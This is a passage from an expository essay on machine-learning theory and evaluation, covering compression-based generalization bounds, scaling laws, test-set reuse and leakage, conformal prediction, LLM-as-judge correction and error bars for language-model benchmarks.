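Wilson argues that none of these results required rethinking generalization. He recommends using a very flexible set of rules with a mild preference for simple ones, which he calls a soft inductive bias, rather than restricting the set. For example, he fitted degree-15 polynomials with a penalty that grew with each power of x. They predicted at least as well as quadratics and unpenalised degree-15 polynomials, regardless of the amount of data or the complexity of the true curve.

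He also points to a bound that can distinguish real labels from random ones. It comes from a small change to the union bound. Instead of giving every rule an equal share of the permitted failure probability δ, the analyst gives rule h a share P(h), chosen before seeing the data. The margin becomes

√((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

If the largest shares go to the rules with the shortest descriptions, ln(1/P(h)) is roughly 0.69 times the number of bits needed to store the rule. For a network with a million 32-bit weights, stored in full and trained on 50,000 images, the margin is about 1,490 percentage points, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Compressing the trained network to 1,000 bytes would reduce the margin to about 24 points.

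A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels cannot be compressed in this way. It must store all the information in the labels, which is about 166,000 bits for ten classes, so the margin is at least 107 percentage points. The same network design can therefore have a useful guarantee when trained on real data but not when trained on random labels. Wilson cites a 2022 bound of this type, which guaranteed with 95% confidence that a network with millions of parameters would misclassify at most 16.6% of CIFAR-10 images.

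Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the word "simple" has changed its meaning. In Vapnik's theory it describes a whole set of rules, and a theorem connects the simplicity of the set to small errors on new cases. In the newer explanations it describes a single rule that can be stated briefly, but a rule that is short in one programming language may be long in another. They acknowledge that the compression bounds are valid, but the bounds are tight only if the rules that fit the data happen to be short in the chosen language. They think the name "Occam's razor" makes this assumption about the problem look like a general principle.

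Both sides are right about different questions. Once someone has trained and compressed a network, the bound applies to it without any assumption that the world is simple. The bound does not explain why networks trained on photographs turn out to be compressible. Wilson argues that neural networks and real data both tend towards low complexity, a claim about the world that researchers have to test field by field. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, Damien Teney and colleagues found in 2025 that standard networks' preference for simple functions is nearly ideal for classifying images but unsuitable for some other tasks, such as learning from tables.

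It is also unclear where the preference comes from. Gradient descent produced it in the least-squares example, but Wilson cites an experiment in which researchers instead drew random weights until a network fit the training data. These networks predicted about as well as trained ones. He suggests that among the settings of a large network that fit the data, those that give simple functions greatly outnumber the rest. Wilson accepts that deep learning is distinctive in other ways, especially in how networks learn their own features.

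Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, think that an implicit bias toward simple functions is an important part of why deep learning works, but that researchers still have to show how training produces it. They want a theory more like those in physics, one that accurately predicts average behaviour instead of bounding the worst case. They concede that theory still plays little role in the everyday practice of deep learning.

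### What theory predicts for language models

Large language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), are often outside the situation that puzzled Zhang and colleagues because, as Wilson notes, many have fewer parameters than training tokens. The most useful regularity for these models is a scaling law that researchers found by experiment, in which the prediction error, or loss, falls as a power of the amount of data, the number of parameters or the amount of computation. If the exponent for data is 0.1, for example, ten times as much text reduces the loss by about 21%, and halving the loss takes about 1,000 times as much text.

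Developers use these laws to plan large training runs, but for years nobody could predict the exponents from theory. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts them for models limited by the amount of data. It uses two measurements of the text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the model sees more of the preceding text.

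A rough argument shows how two such measurements could determine the exponent. With D tokens of training text, sampling noise hides any correlation smaller than about 1/√D. If correlations fade with distance t as t^(−β), a model can learn from tokens up to a distance of about D^(1/(2β)). If the remaining uncertainty falls as t^(−γ), the loss falls as D^(−γ/(2β)). Cagnetta and colleagues' formula has no adjustable parameters, and its predictions closely matched the results for two kinds of language model trained from scratch on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. This is a success for theory, although the formula does not cover training runs limited by model size or computing power.

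Theory also helps developers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. The best rate normally changes as a network gets wider. By studying infinitely wide networks, researchers worked out how to rescale the weights and steps so that the best rate stays nearly constant. Developers can then tune the rate on a small model, with less computation, and use it for a large one. Simon and colleagues add that the theory does not fully explain why this works so well at practical widths.

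Successive tokens in a text are not independent, so generalization bounds for language models could not simply assume independence, which Breiman considered the theory's only assumption. The first useful bounds, in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), avoided this problem by treating each document as one independent case. They covered models with over 800 million parameters, but only after the models were compressed so severely that they wrote poor text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) used the theory of martingales, which compares each outcome with what one would expect given everything before it and so does not need independence. This made it possible to count tokens instead of documents and to obtain bounds for LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters and writes good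 text.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, studied how the guarantee changes when developers increase model size and data together in the most efficient proportion. Their bound depends on the number of parameters per token, how much the loss varies, and how much accuracy the model loses when its weights are rounded to save space. As models grow, the number of parameters per token stays constant and the other two quantities fall, so the guaranteed gap between training loss and loss on new text shrinks. The guarantee covers predicting tokens in text like the training text. Because people sometimes write false things, a model can predict such text well and still give false answers.

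## What accuracy on held-out data does and does not establish

Generalization bounds combine a model's training error with some fact about the model, such as the capacity of its set of rules or its compressed size. Checking accuracy on held-out data requires no such fact, so Breiman could recommend the same check for a linear regression and a forest of 100 trees. The check's reliability depends on where the test cases came from and what the analyst did with them.

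### Why a single test is unbiased

The argument has four steps:

1. The analyst fits a rule φ to the training cases and then stops changing it.
2. A new case (X, Y) comes from the same distribution, independently of the training cases. By definition, its expected loss, E[L(Y, φ(X))], is the generalization error.
3. Every case in the test set is a draw of this kind and has the same expected loss.
4. The test error is the average of these losses, and the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values.

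The expected test error therefore equals the generalization error, although the error on any one test set may be too high or too low by chance. This holds whether or not φ is true, simple or readable, and for any number of inputs.

Efron states the result for the average over all the training sets an analyst might have drawn. This version suits cross-validation because the ten rules it tests don't include the one the analyst will finally use. With the hepatitis data, each of the ten is trained on 139 or 140 patients, and the final rule is trained on all 155. The cross-validated error therefore estimates the method's error when trained on about 140 patients, and it usually overestimates the final rule's error slightly.

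The argument fails if future cases come from a different distribution, if the analyst changes the rule after seeing test results, or if the training data contains information about the test cases.

### Random splits and changing conditions

Efron's random forest misclassified one of 51 men when he divided the prostate study at random. He then repeated the analysis, training on the men with the lowest ID numbers and testing on those with the highest, with the same numbers of healthy men and cancer patients in each set. The forest now made 12 errors, so its error rate rose from 2% to 24%. The rate for boosted trees rose from 4% to 28%. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, since the forest never made more than seven errors in his 100 random divisions.

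Efron suspects that the men joined the study in order of their ID numbers and that small differences in method arose over time. The healthy men's data gave some support for this, since one of the main patterns of gene activity rose with ID number, but the cancer patients showed no such trend. Whatever the cause, a random division hides it, because men with low and high ID numbers then appear in both the training and test sets. Efron writes that he would worry about recommending the random forest to a friend concerned about prostate cancer.

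He also built a simulation in which the cause is known. One person joins a study each day for 400 days, with assignments alternating between treatment and control, and the task is to predict each person's group from measurements of 200 genes. A gene's measurements are usually pure noise, but during occasional 30-day episodes they average 2 in one group and −2 in the other, with the higher group chosen at random. Each gene has about one such episode, so around 15 genes are informative on any given day.

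A random forest had an error rate of 19% on 80 randomly chosen test days, because it had learned which genes were active on the neighbouring days, most of which were in the training set. When the test set was the last 80 days instead, the error rate was 45%, close to guessing. An episode that started in the training period could last at most 29 days into the test period, so nothing the forest had learned was useful for the last 50 days or so.

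Traditional models also drift. Efron's logistic regression for newborn babies had a cross-validated error rate of 20% on the first year's data and an error rate of 22% on 246 babies from the second year. Some coefficients changed a good deal (one fell from 1.10 to 0.41), though the two sets of coefficients had a correlation of 0.79. Efron conjectures that the many weak predictors in a forest are more likely to be short-lived than the few strong ones in a traditional model. Comparing the two studies can't settle this, because they differ in subject, size and probably how much conditions changed, and Efron does not report how a forest did on the second year's babies.

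Hoadley's experience in credit scoring points the other way. In his comment on Breiman's article, he recommends building models in which no variable is much more important than the others, because any variable's relationship to the outcome may change. His Fat Scorecard, which spread its weight over 27 characteristics, still beat the thinner one after three years. (He reports which scorecard won, not how much accuracy either one lost.)

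Both men may be right about their own data. Spreading the weight across many variables protects a model when the variables change one at a time, as when a lender alters one of its rules, but it helps little when a change in laboratory procedure shifts thousands of gene measurements together.

Hoadley warned that a test sample is supposed to represent the future population but is usually a random sample of the current one. Fair, Isaac guarded against changes in the population by monitoring its models after release and limiting the influence of individual characteristics. Breiman agreed that an accurate model must be modified to stay accurate in a new context, but thought this might require only new data, not a new modeling method.

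A better test imitates the intended use, as Breiman's did in the ozone project. Efron suggests a similar test for a rule that estimates the brightness of supernovas. Astronomers can check the rule only on fairly near supernovas but want to use it on distant ones, so he would put the most distant of the known cases in the test set. Such a test still covers only changes that have already happened. Google's flu predictor, which Efron mentions, did better than the official US estimates for a few years before it failed.

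### Reusing the test set

Hoadley also asked how an analyst can tune an algorithm and still get an unbiased estimate of its error. He wrote that people in industry and academia sometimes do a little tinkering, "which involves peeking at the test sample". He compared this to adjusting a data model until it passes a test of fit.

A small calculation shows how much reusing a test set can inflate a score. Suppose a competition has 1,000 yes–no test cases whose answers were decided by coin toss, so no rule can be right more than half the time on new cases. An entrant submits random guesses and sees only the score of each submission. The entrant then reverses every submission that scored below 50% and combines them all by majority vote. The table gives the combined submission's expected score on the same test set.

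| Random submissions | Best single submission | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 99% |

Picking the best submission does limited harm because the best score among many guesses rises only slowly as more are added. The vote does far more harm because the entrant built it from the earlier scores, combining the little that each one reveals about the hidden answers. Its accuracy depends on the ratio of submissions to test cases, so the test set must grow in proportion to the number of submissions to keep the harm constant.

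Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) studied this problem in general in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*. If an analyst fixes m questions in advance, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound imply that the number of test cases needed grows only with the logarithm of m. Going from 100 questions to 10,000 doubles it. If each question can depend on earlier answers, and the answers are plain averages over the test set, the number can grow in proportion to m, so the same change can require a hundred times as many test cases. Dwork and colleagues connect this with Freedman's paradox, in which an analyst who fits a regression to variables unrelated to the outcome, drops the insignificant ones and refits will find "significant" relationships that do not exist.

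Their solution comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without revealing any individual's record. An algorithm is differentially private if changing one record barely changes the probability of any result. Dwork and colleagues prove that an analyst who sees the test set only through such an algorithm cannot overfit to it by much. If the algorithm adds random noise to each answer, the required number of cases grows roughly with the square root of m. In the example above, that means about 28 times as many cases, including a logarithmic factor.

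They also designed a "reusable holdout". The analyst explores the training data freely and submits each finding to an algorithm, which compares the training and test results. If the results are close, the algorithm confirms only that there is no overfitting. Otherwise, it estimates the correct value. The analyst therefore learns something new about the test set only after overfitting to the training set, and can make an enormous number of checks if overfitting does not happen too often.

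### Evidence from ImageNet and Kaggle

By this theory, the most popular benchmarks in machine learning should have been useless within a few years. Researchers had tuned image classifiers on the same public test images for almost a decade. To check whether the theory held, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two of these benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They took images from the original sources and followed the original selection and labelling procedures as closely as they could.

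Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the order of the models hardly changed, and for ImageNet a straight line described the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

A model that scored 76% on the original images would be expected to score 64.2% on the new ones, and a model that scored 80% would be expected to score 68.6%, so the better model's lead grows from 4 points to 4.4. If years of tuning had fitted models to the particular test images, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the original ones. On CIFAR-10, each point gained on the original images corresponded to a gain of about 1.7 points on the new ones.

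Recht and colleagues divide the fall in accuracy into the effects of reusing the old test set, differences between the old and new images, and sampling error, which was too small to matter much. They think the differences between the images account for most of the fall. To see how sensitive accuracy was to the choice of images, they made three versions of the new ImageNet test set. In all three, paid workers had judged whether each image belonged to its class.

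| How the researchers chose images | Average share of workers who accepted an image | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the acceptance rates of the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Accepted by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest acceptance rates | 93% | +2.1 points |

Scores on the first and last versions differ by about 14 points, as wide as the range among nearly all the neural networks tested, even though the researchers had removed wrongly labelled images from every version. This is strong evidence that small choices in building a test set can change the score. Such choices do not fully explain the 11.8 points, since the original images had an average acceptance rate of 71%, almost the same as the first version's.

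Logan Engstrom and colleagues explained much of the rest in 2020. Only about ten workers had judged each new image, so the measured acceptance rates were noisy. Many images that seemed to match the originals had high acceptance rates by chance and were really harder. After the team corrected for this, only about 3.6 points of the drop remained unexplained. Reuse of the test set could still be responsible for some of that, because Recht and colleagues concede that their results cannot rule out a loss of accuracy that affects all models equally.

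Machine-learning competitions on the website Kaggle allow a cleaner comparison. Kaggle divides each test set into a public part, used for the scores entrants see during the competition, and a private part, used to decide the winner. The division is usually random, so a gap between the two scores cannot come from a difference in distribution. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*.

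Roelofs and colleagues found little or no overfitting to the public part of the test data in most competitions. Among the top tenth of submissions, the gap was somewhat larger than chance would explain, but typically less than one percentage point of accuracy. In an insurance-purchase prediction competition with 24,532 submissions, the best public scores were about one point too high. They traced most of the large gaps to very small test sets or non-random splits. For example, one competition on brain recordings had thousands of test cases but only seven human subjects. They conclude that distribution shift may be a more pressing problem than test-data reuse.

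Reuse can still affect who wins. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest to detect the Higgs boson in which the entrant leading the public leaderboard had adjusted settings semi-automatically to raise the public score, and finished eighth. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) warns that entrants can easily overfit a public leaderboard, and illustrates this partly with the competitions that had the largest gaps. These accounts are compatible with the survey, because an error of half a point can move someone several places when many entrants are almost level.

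The vote described above was a deliberate attack, whereas most entrants are trying to improve their models and tend to use similar methods. Recht and colleagues found that many CIFAR-10 networks made the same mistakes, so a thousand submissions may amount to far fewer independent evaluations on the test set.

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed a leaderboard that limits how much information repeated scores reveal, and suggested that researchers may already follow something like it informally. In *The Ladder* (2015), they used it to recalculate the results of a Kaggle competition with 1,785 submissions. The rankings were very close to the originals, so there was little overfitting for the new leaderboard to prevent.

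The danger is greater when a test set is small and many people use it. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) gives the example of the ARC Prize, a contest based on visual puzzles. By 2024, its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks, and they acknowledged the risk.

### Leakage from the test data into training

A test set used only once can still give a meaningless result if information about its cases was used to build the model. Suppose a study measures 10,000 genes in 50 sick and 50 healthy people, and none of the genes has anything to do with the disease. The analyst uses all 100 people to pick the 20 genes that differ most between the groups, then runs a cross-validation using only those genes. The estimated error rate will be about 7%, although the true rate on new patients is 50%.

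The analyst mistakenly chose the genes using all 100 people. Those genes differ between the groups by chance, and the people in each test fold contributed to that difference. If the analyst chose the genes again within each training set, the cross-validated error would be about 50%.

*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, cites reviews from 17 fields that found such leakage in a total of 294 papers. A later count on their project's website reached 648 papers in 30 fields. These counts show that the problem is widespread but not how common it is, because they include only errors that someone looked for and found.

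Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage. Some result from failing to separate training and test data, for example by selecting variables before the split or by leaving copies of the same record on both sides. Others come from using an input that would not be available in practice. A hepatitis model that included a drug given only to dying patients would predict deaths well, but too late to help the doctor. The rest come from test sets that do not represent the cases of interest, for example after splitting data at random when the task is to predict the future.

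Kapoor and Narayanan examined civil war prediction in detail, where political scientists had reported that complex models were far more accurate than logistic regression. They reanalysed 12 papers with complete code and data. Four claimed a clear advantage for complex models, and all four had leakage. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Two others reused the resulting dataset, and the fourth included inputs that were partly proxies for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantially better than logistic regression.

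Filling in missing values can reveal the outcome to the model. Suppose half the records lack a figure for farm exports, and the analyst fills each gap with the average for records with the same outcome. Every gap before a war now contains one number, and every gap before a year of peace contains another. A decision tree can isolate the two numbers with a few splits and then predict all the filled-in cases perfectly, including those in the test set. The two numbers would be harder to exploit with a linear equation, which may be one reason why leakage favours flexible models.

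As with the civil war results, machine learning's advantage disappeared in the fair comparisons in the medical review by Christodoulou and colleagues. Held-out accuracy was meant to stop researchers from overrating new methods, but it does so only if someone also checks how the researchers prepared the data.

### Rankings and scores

Hardt has since tried to explain why benchmarks worked even though researchers ignored the statistical advice to lock test sets away. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that introduces his 2025 book of the same name, he argues that model rankings carry over surprisingly well from one dataset to another, but accuracy figures do not. His best example is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that researchers made as different from ImageNet as possible in everything but size. When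 they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

Breiman wanted accuracy to measure how closely a model's outputs match nature's, which requires the accuracy figure itself to be correct. Hardt argues that a benchmark is a good way to find out which of two methods is better, but a poor way to find out how often either will be wrong in use. A hospital deciding whether to rely on a model needs to know that error rate. The ranking of methods can also change on unfamiliar data, as it did for D'Amour and colleagues' 50 image networks.

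Hardt thinks language models have made even the rankings less reliable. Their developers train them on huge amounts of text from the internet, and outsiders don't know how much of it resembles the test. A worse model may score higher because it saw more of this material. He suggests training every model further on the same task-specific data before comparing them, to even out this advantage.

A different problem arises when a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking: adding a model can reverse the order of two others. Hardt compares this to the problem of designing a fair voting system. Suppose a benchmark ranks models by their average place on five tasks, and model A beats model B on three of them. A leads with an average of 1.4 to B's 1.6. Now add a weak model C that comes last on those three tasks but finishes between B and A on the other two. A's average becomes 1.8 and B's stays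 at 1.6, so B takes the lead, although neither model has changed.

Researchers have also tried using one model to grade another. Hardt reports that such judges favour their own output, and that when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, the best statistical correction saves at most half of the human grading. Another idea is to keep adding test cases that current models get wrong. According to *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a summary of work at the same institute, Hardt's group proved that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds.

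### Comparison with goodness-of-fit tests

Breiman recommended held-out accuracy as a replacement for goodness-of-fit tests, so its failures are best judged against theirs.

| Problem | Held-out accuracy | Goodness-of-fit test |
|---|---|---|
| Many inputs | The estimate stays unbiased | The test seldom detects a wrong model |
| Choosing among models | Gives each model a score | Many contradictory models can pass |
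| Adjusting the model after seeing results | Makes the score too high | Makes the test invalid |
| An input that contains the outcome | Raises the score | May go unnoticed |
| Later conditions that differ | A random split hides the change | The test covers only the data in hand |

Held-out accuracy has an advantage in the first two rows, though it cannot distinguish between models that are about equally accurate. In the other three rows, neither method is reliable. Breiman objected to testing a model's fit on data that the analyst has already used to adjust the model. His objection applies equally to a test set that the analyst consulted while developing the model, but the evidence from Kaggle suggests that the resulting error is usually small. Testing on fresh data solves this problem for both methods.

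Changing conditions are harder to deal with, but the older habits of data modelling can help. An analyst who suspects drift can plot a model's errors against the date or the order of enrolment. Efron did something similar when he looked for patterns that rose with the men's ID numbers. He would have had no reason to look if he had relied on the forest's error rate on a random half of the men.

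## Sampling error, from single predictions to tests of language models

Efron's random forest misclassified one of 51 men, an error rate of 2%. A different 51 men from the same population might have produced no errors, or three. Statisticians call this sampling variation. *Efron Updates breiman's "two cultures" essay*, a post on the blog Mad (Data) Scientist, describes it as the widest gap between the two cultures. According to the post, sampling variation "forms the very core of statistics, while ML mostly ignores it".

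The evidence for this is one blogger's reading and conversations over the years. On Twitter, a prominent machine-learning researcher replied that sampling variation is not an issue for causal models. That is mistaken, because a drug's apparent effect can be an accident of which patients entered the study. But the post is also wrong to describe machine-learning theory as inequalities about the data with "no connection to a population". The bounds of Hoeffding and Vapnik limit a rule's error on new cases drawn from the same population.

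The criticism fits everyday practice better than theory. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Evan Miller (2024) wrote that AI companies usually print the highest benchmark score in bold without necessarily testing whether the lead is more than chance. There are signs of change, such as the author checklist in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), which requires researchers to declare whether their results have error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests. They should also state which source of variation the error bars capture, such as the choice of test cases or the random starting weights.

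### An interval for one error in 51

The textbook 95% confidence interval for an error rate p̂, measured on n cases, is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

The normal-approximation interval relies on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent cases is approximately normally distributed. For one error in 51 cases, the interval runs from −1.8% to 5.8%. An error rate can't be negative, and the checklist warns authors against error bars that extend below zero.

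The upper end is also too low. The formula calculates the spread as if the true error rate were the measured 2%. If the true rate were 8%, a test on 51 men would still produce one error or none about 8% of the time. The Wilson interval avoids this mistake by calculating the standard error from each possible true rate p, and it includes every p within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate. A Bayesian interval can be calculated by treating all error rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely at first, then updating on the data.

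| Method | 95% interval for 1 error in 51 |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −1.8% to 5.8% |
| Wilson | 0.3% to 10.3% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely at first | 0.5% to 10.3% |

The forest's true error rate could therefore be five times the measured rate. The test also cannot distinguish the forest from boosted trees, which made two errors on the same men. But it can distinguish the forest from the support vector machine, which made 11 errors, so at least ten men were misclassified only by the support vector machine and at most one only by the forest. If the two methods were equally accurate, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

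These intervals are valid whatever the relationship between gene activity and cancer, as long as the cases are independent and come from one distribution. They account only for sampling error. When Efron divided the men by ID number, the forest's error rate was 24%, far outside all three intervals.

An analyst who reports the best of many models needs wider confidence intervals. The blog post recommends the Bonferroni method, which uses the union bound to allow for all of the models. With 100 combinations of settings, each interval extends 3.48 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 1.96.

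### Ranges for single predictions

Conformal prediction gives a doctor a range for one patient, which a confidence interval for the error rate does not, and it works with any algorithm. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Vapnik and others developed it from the late 1990s. Bradic and Zhu list it among the tools for inference that statisticians have since built around algorithmic models.

The simplest version is called split conformal prediction. Suppose a hospital uses a random forest to predict how many days patients will stay, and wants a range that is right 90% of the time:

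1. Train the forest without n of the patients, who form the calibration set. Here n is 19.
2. Use the forest to predict each calibration patient's stay, and record the size of the error in days.
3. Sort the errors and take the kth smallest, where k is 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. Here k is 18.
4. For a new patient, report the forest's prediction plus or minus that error.

If the three largest errors are 4.4, 5.2 and 9.0 days, the 18th smallest is 5.2. A patient with a predicted stay of 11 days then gets a range of 5.8 to 16.2 days.

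The guarantee requires the 19 calibration patients and the new one to be exchangeable, which means that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. Independent cases from one distribution always meet this condition. The argument is short:

1. The forest learned from none of these 20 patients, so their 20 errors are exchangeable too.
2. If there are no ties, the new patient's error is equally likely to be the smallest of the 20, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest.
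3. The range contains the true stay exactly when the new patient's error is among the 18 smallest.
4. The probability of this is 18/20, or 90%.

The argument holds for samples of any size, and for a bad forest as well as a good one. A bad forest makes larger errors, so its ranges are wider, but they remain valid. Breiman's preference for accurate models still makes sense, because accuracy narrows the ranges.

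The 90% is an average over calibration sets as well as new patients. A hospital has only one calibration set. If it contains 19 patients, there is about an 8% chance that the ranges will be right less than 80% of the time. With 999 patients, the actual rate will usually be within one or two points of 90%.

It is also an average over different kinds of patient. Suppose 80% of patients are mildly ill and have predictable stays, while the stays of the severely ill vary widely. Ranges of the same width for everyone might be right for 98% of the mild patients and 58% of the severe ones. The overall figure is

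0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%

The guarantee is met, but a severely ill patient who relies on it is badly misled.

The hospital could calibrate the two groups separately, which requires at least nine calibration patients in each for a 90% range, and preferably many more. It could also divide each error by its predicted size, so that the ranges widen for harder cases. Neither remedy guarantees 90% coverage for each individual. If the inputs include continuous measurements such as blood pressure, hardly any patient has an exact match in the calibration set. Other patients' errors are informative only if similar patients have similar outcomes, which is an assumption about how the data arose. Without such an assumption, guaranteeing 90% coverage for every possible patient would require ranges of unlimited width.

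For a yes–no outcome, the result is a set of possible outcomes instead of a range. The set for a hepatitis patient might contain "survival", "death" or both. If it contains both, neither outcome can be ruled out at the chosen level of confidence.

### Correcting machine labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses an algorithm's predictions to estimate an average. The analyst has many cases for which only the algorithm's prediction f(x) is available, and a few for which someone has also recorded the true outcome y. The estimate is

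average of f(x) over the N unlabelled cases + average of (y − f(x)) over the n labelled cases

The second term measures how far off the predictions are on average, and adding it cancels their bias. The standard error is approximately

√(variance of f(x) / N + variance of (y − f(x)) / n)

Good predictions make y − f(x) small, so a few labelled cases are enough to estimate the correction precisely. Survey statisticians have long used the same calculation, which they call the "difference estimator".

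For example, a developer wants to know how often a language model answers questions correctly. A second model, the judge, grades 10,000 answers and accepts 70% of them. People and the judge both grade another 400 answers, chosen at random from the same source. The judge accepts 284 of these (71%) and the people accept 256 (64%). The correction is therefore −7 percentage points, which lowers the estimate from 70% to 63%.

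| Method | Estimated accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 answers | 70% | 69.1% to 70.9% |
| People alone, 400 answers | 64% | 59.3% to 68.7% |
| Judge, corrected with the 400 answers | 63% | 59.7% to 66.3% |

(The last interval assumes that the judge disagreed with the people on 44 of the 400 answers, wrongly accepting 36 and wrongly rejecting eight.)

The judge alone gives the narrowest interval, but the interval is centered on the wrong value because marking more answers does not reduce the judge's bias. The corrected estimate is as precise as one from about 810 human-marked answers, so the judge saves about half of the human work. Hardt's limit of one half applies when the model under test is at least as good as the judge. In this example the judge is better than the model, so a more accurate judge could save more. A useless judge would make the interval wider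 than human marking alone would, so later versions of the method give the machine's predictions less weight when they are poor.

Epidemiologists had met the same problem with imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) cites a 1978 article by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen on estimating how common a disease is from a screening test. Their formula is

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

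Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts (248 of 256, or 97%), and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects (108 of 144, or 75%). Applying the formula to the judge's 70% gives 62.6%, almost the same as before.

### Error bars for language-model benchmarks

Miller, who works at the AI company Anthropic, applies ordinary survey statistics to the benchmarks that developers use to compare language models. He treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from an imaginary, infinite population of similar questions. A score then has a standard error like any other average, and he recommends printing it in brackets beneath the score.

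The simple formula fails when questions come in groups. A reading test may have a dozen or more questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will get many of them wrong together. Miller borrows clustered standard errors from the social sciences, which add the products of the deviations for every pair of questions in the same group:

clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) over all such pairs

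Here sᵢ is the score on question i and s̄ is the average score. The sum counts each pair in both orders. The products tend to cancel if the scores in a group are unrelated, while each group counts as one question if its scores always match. Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic's models on three real benchmarks. The last column, calculated from his results, shows how many independent questions would give the same precision.

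| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,800 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but measures a score less precisely. To make a benchmark more precise, a developer should therefore add new passages before adding more questions about the old ones. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), which discusses how to plan the precision of such tests, cites medical research on a similar problem, how large pilot studies should be for trials that randomise whole groups of patients.

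When two models answer the same questions, comparing their results question by question gives much smaller error bars. Suppose model A answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and model B answers 670. An analyst who treats the scores as separate samples gets a difference of 3 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 7.1. But both models were right on 620 of the questions and both were wrong on 250. Only the other 130 help determine which model is better, and A was right on 80 of those and B on 50. The paired interval runs from 0.8 to 5.2, so A's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Miller calls this reduction in error "free" because it requires no extra questions.

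A language model's answers to the same question also vary, because the model chooses each token partly at random. Miller divides the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from this randomness. Asking each question several times reduces the second part. In his example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Two answers per question then reduce the total variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but more answers can never reduce it by more than two thirds.

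Miller advises against the alternative of removing the randomness by having the model always choose the most probable token. On a true–false test, a model that gets one question right 60% of the time and another 40% of the time would then always get the first right and the second wrong. This moves the scores on different questions further apart, and in one of his examples it triples the part of the variance that repeated answers cannot reduce.

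He also gives a formula for how many questions a comparison needs. With two models whose scores on each question have a correlation of 0.5, and no randomness in the answers, detecting a true difference of 3 points with 80% probability takes about 969 independent questions:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (1/9) / 0.03² ≈ 969

The 1/9 is the variance of the difference between the models' scores on a question. Detecting a difference half as large would require four times as many questions.

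Many newer benchmarks are much smaller because experts have to write the questions. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using the central limit theorem for small benchmarks. Their examples include benchmarks with 15 competition mathematics problems and 75 machine-learning contests. They also mention a set of 510 annotated legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million.

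They tested the textbook interval on simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They drew a true accuracy at random between 0 and 100%, generated results from it, and checked whether the interval contained it. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%. Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time, even on the smallest benchmarks.

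The textbook interval fails worst when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. If a model answers all 20 questions in a benchmark correctly, the textbook standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. The two intervals differ little when accuracy is near 50%. For 50 correct answers out of 100, the textbook interval is 40.2% to 59.8% and the Wilson interval is 40.4% to 59.6%.

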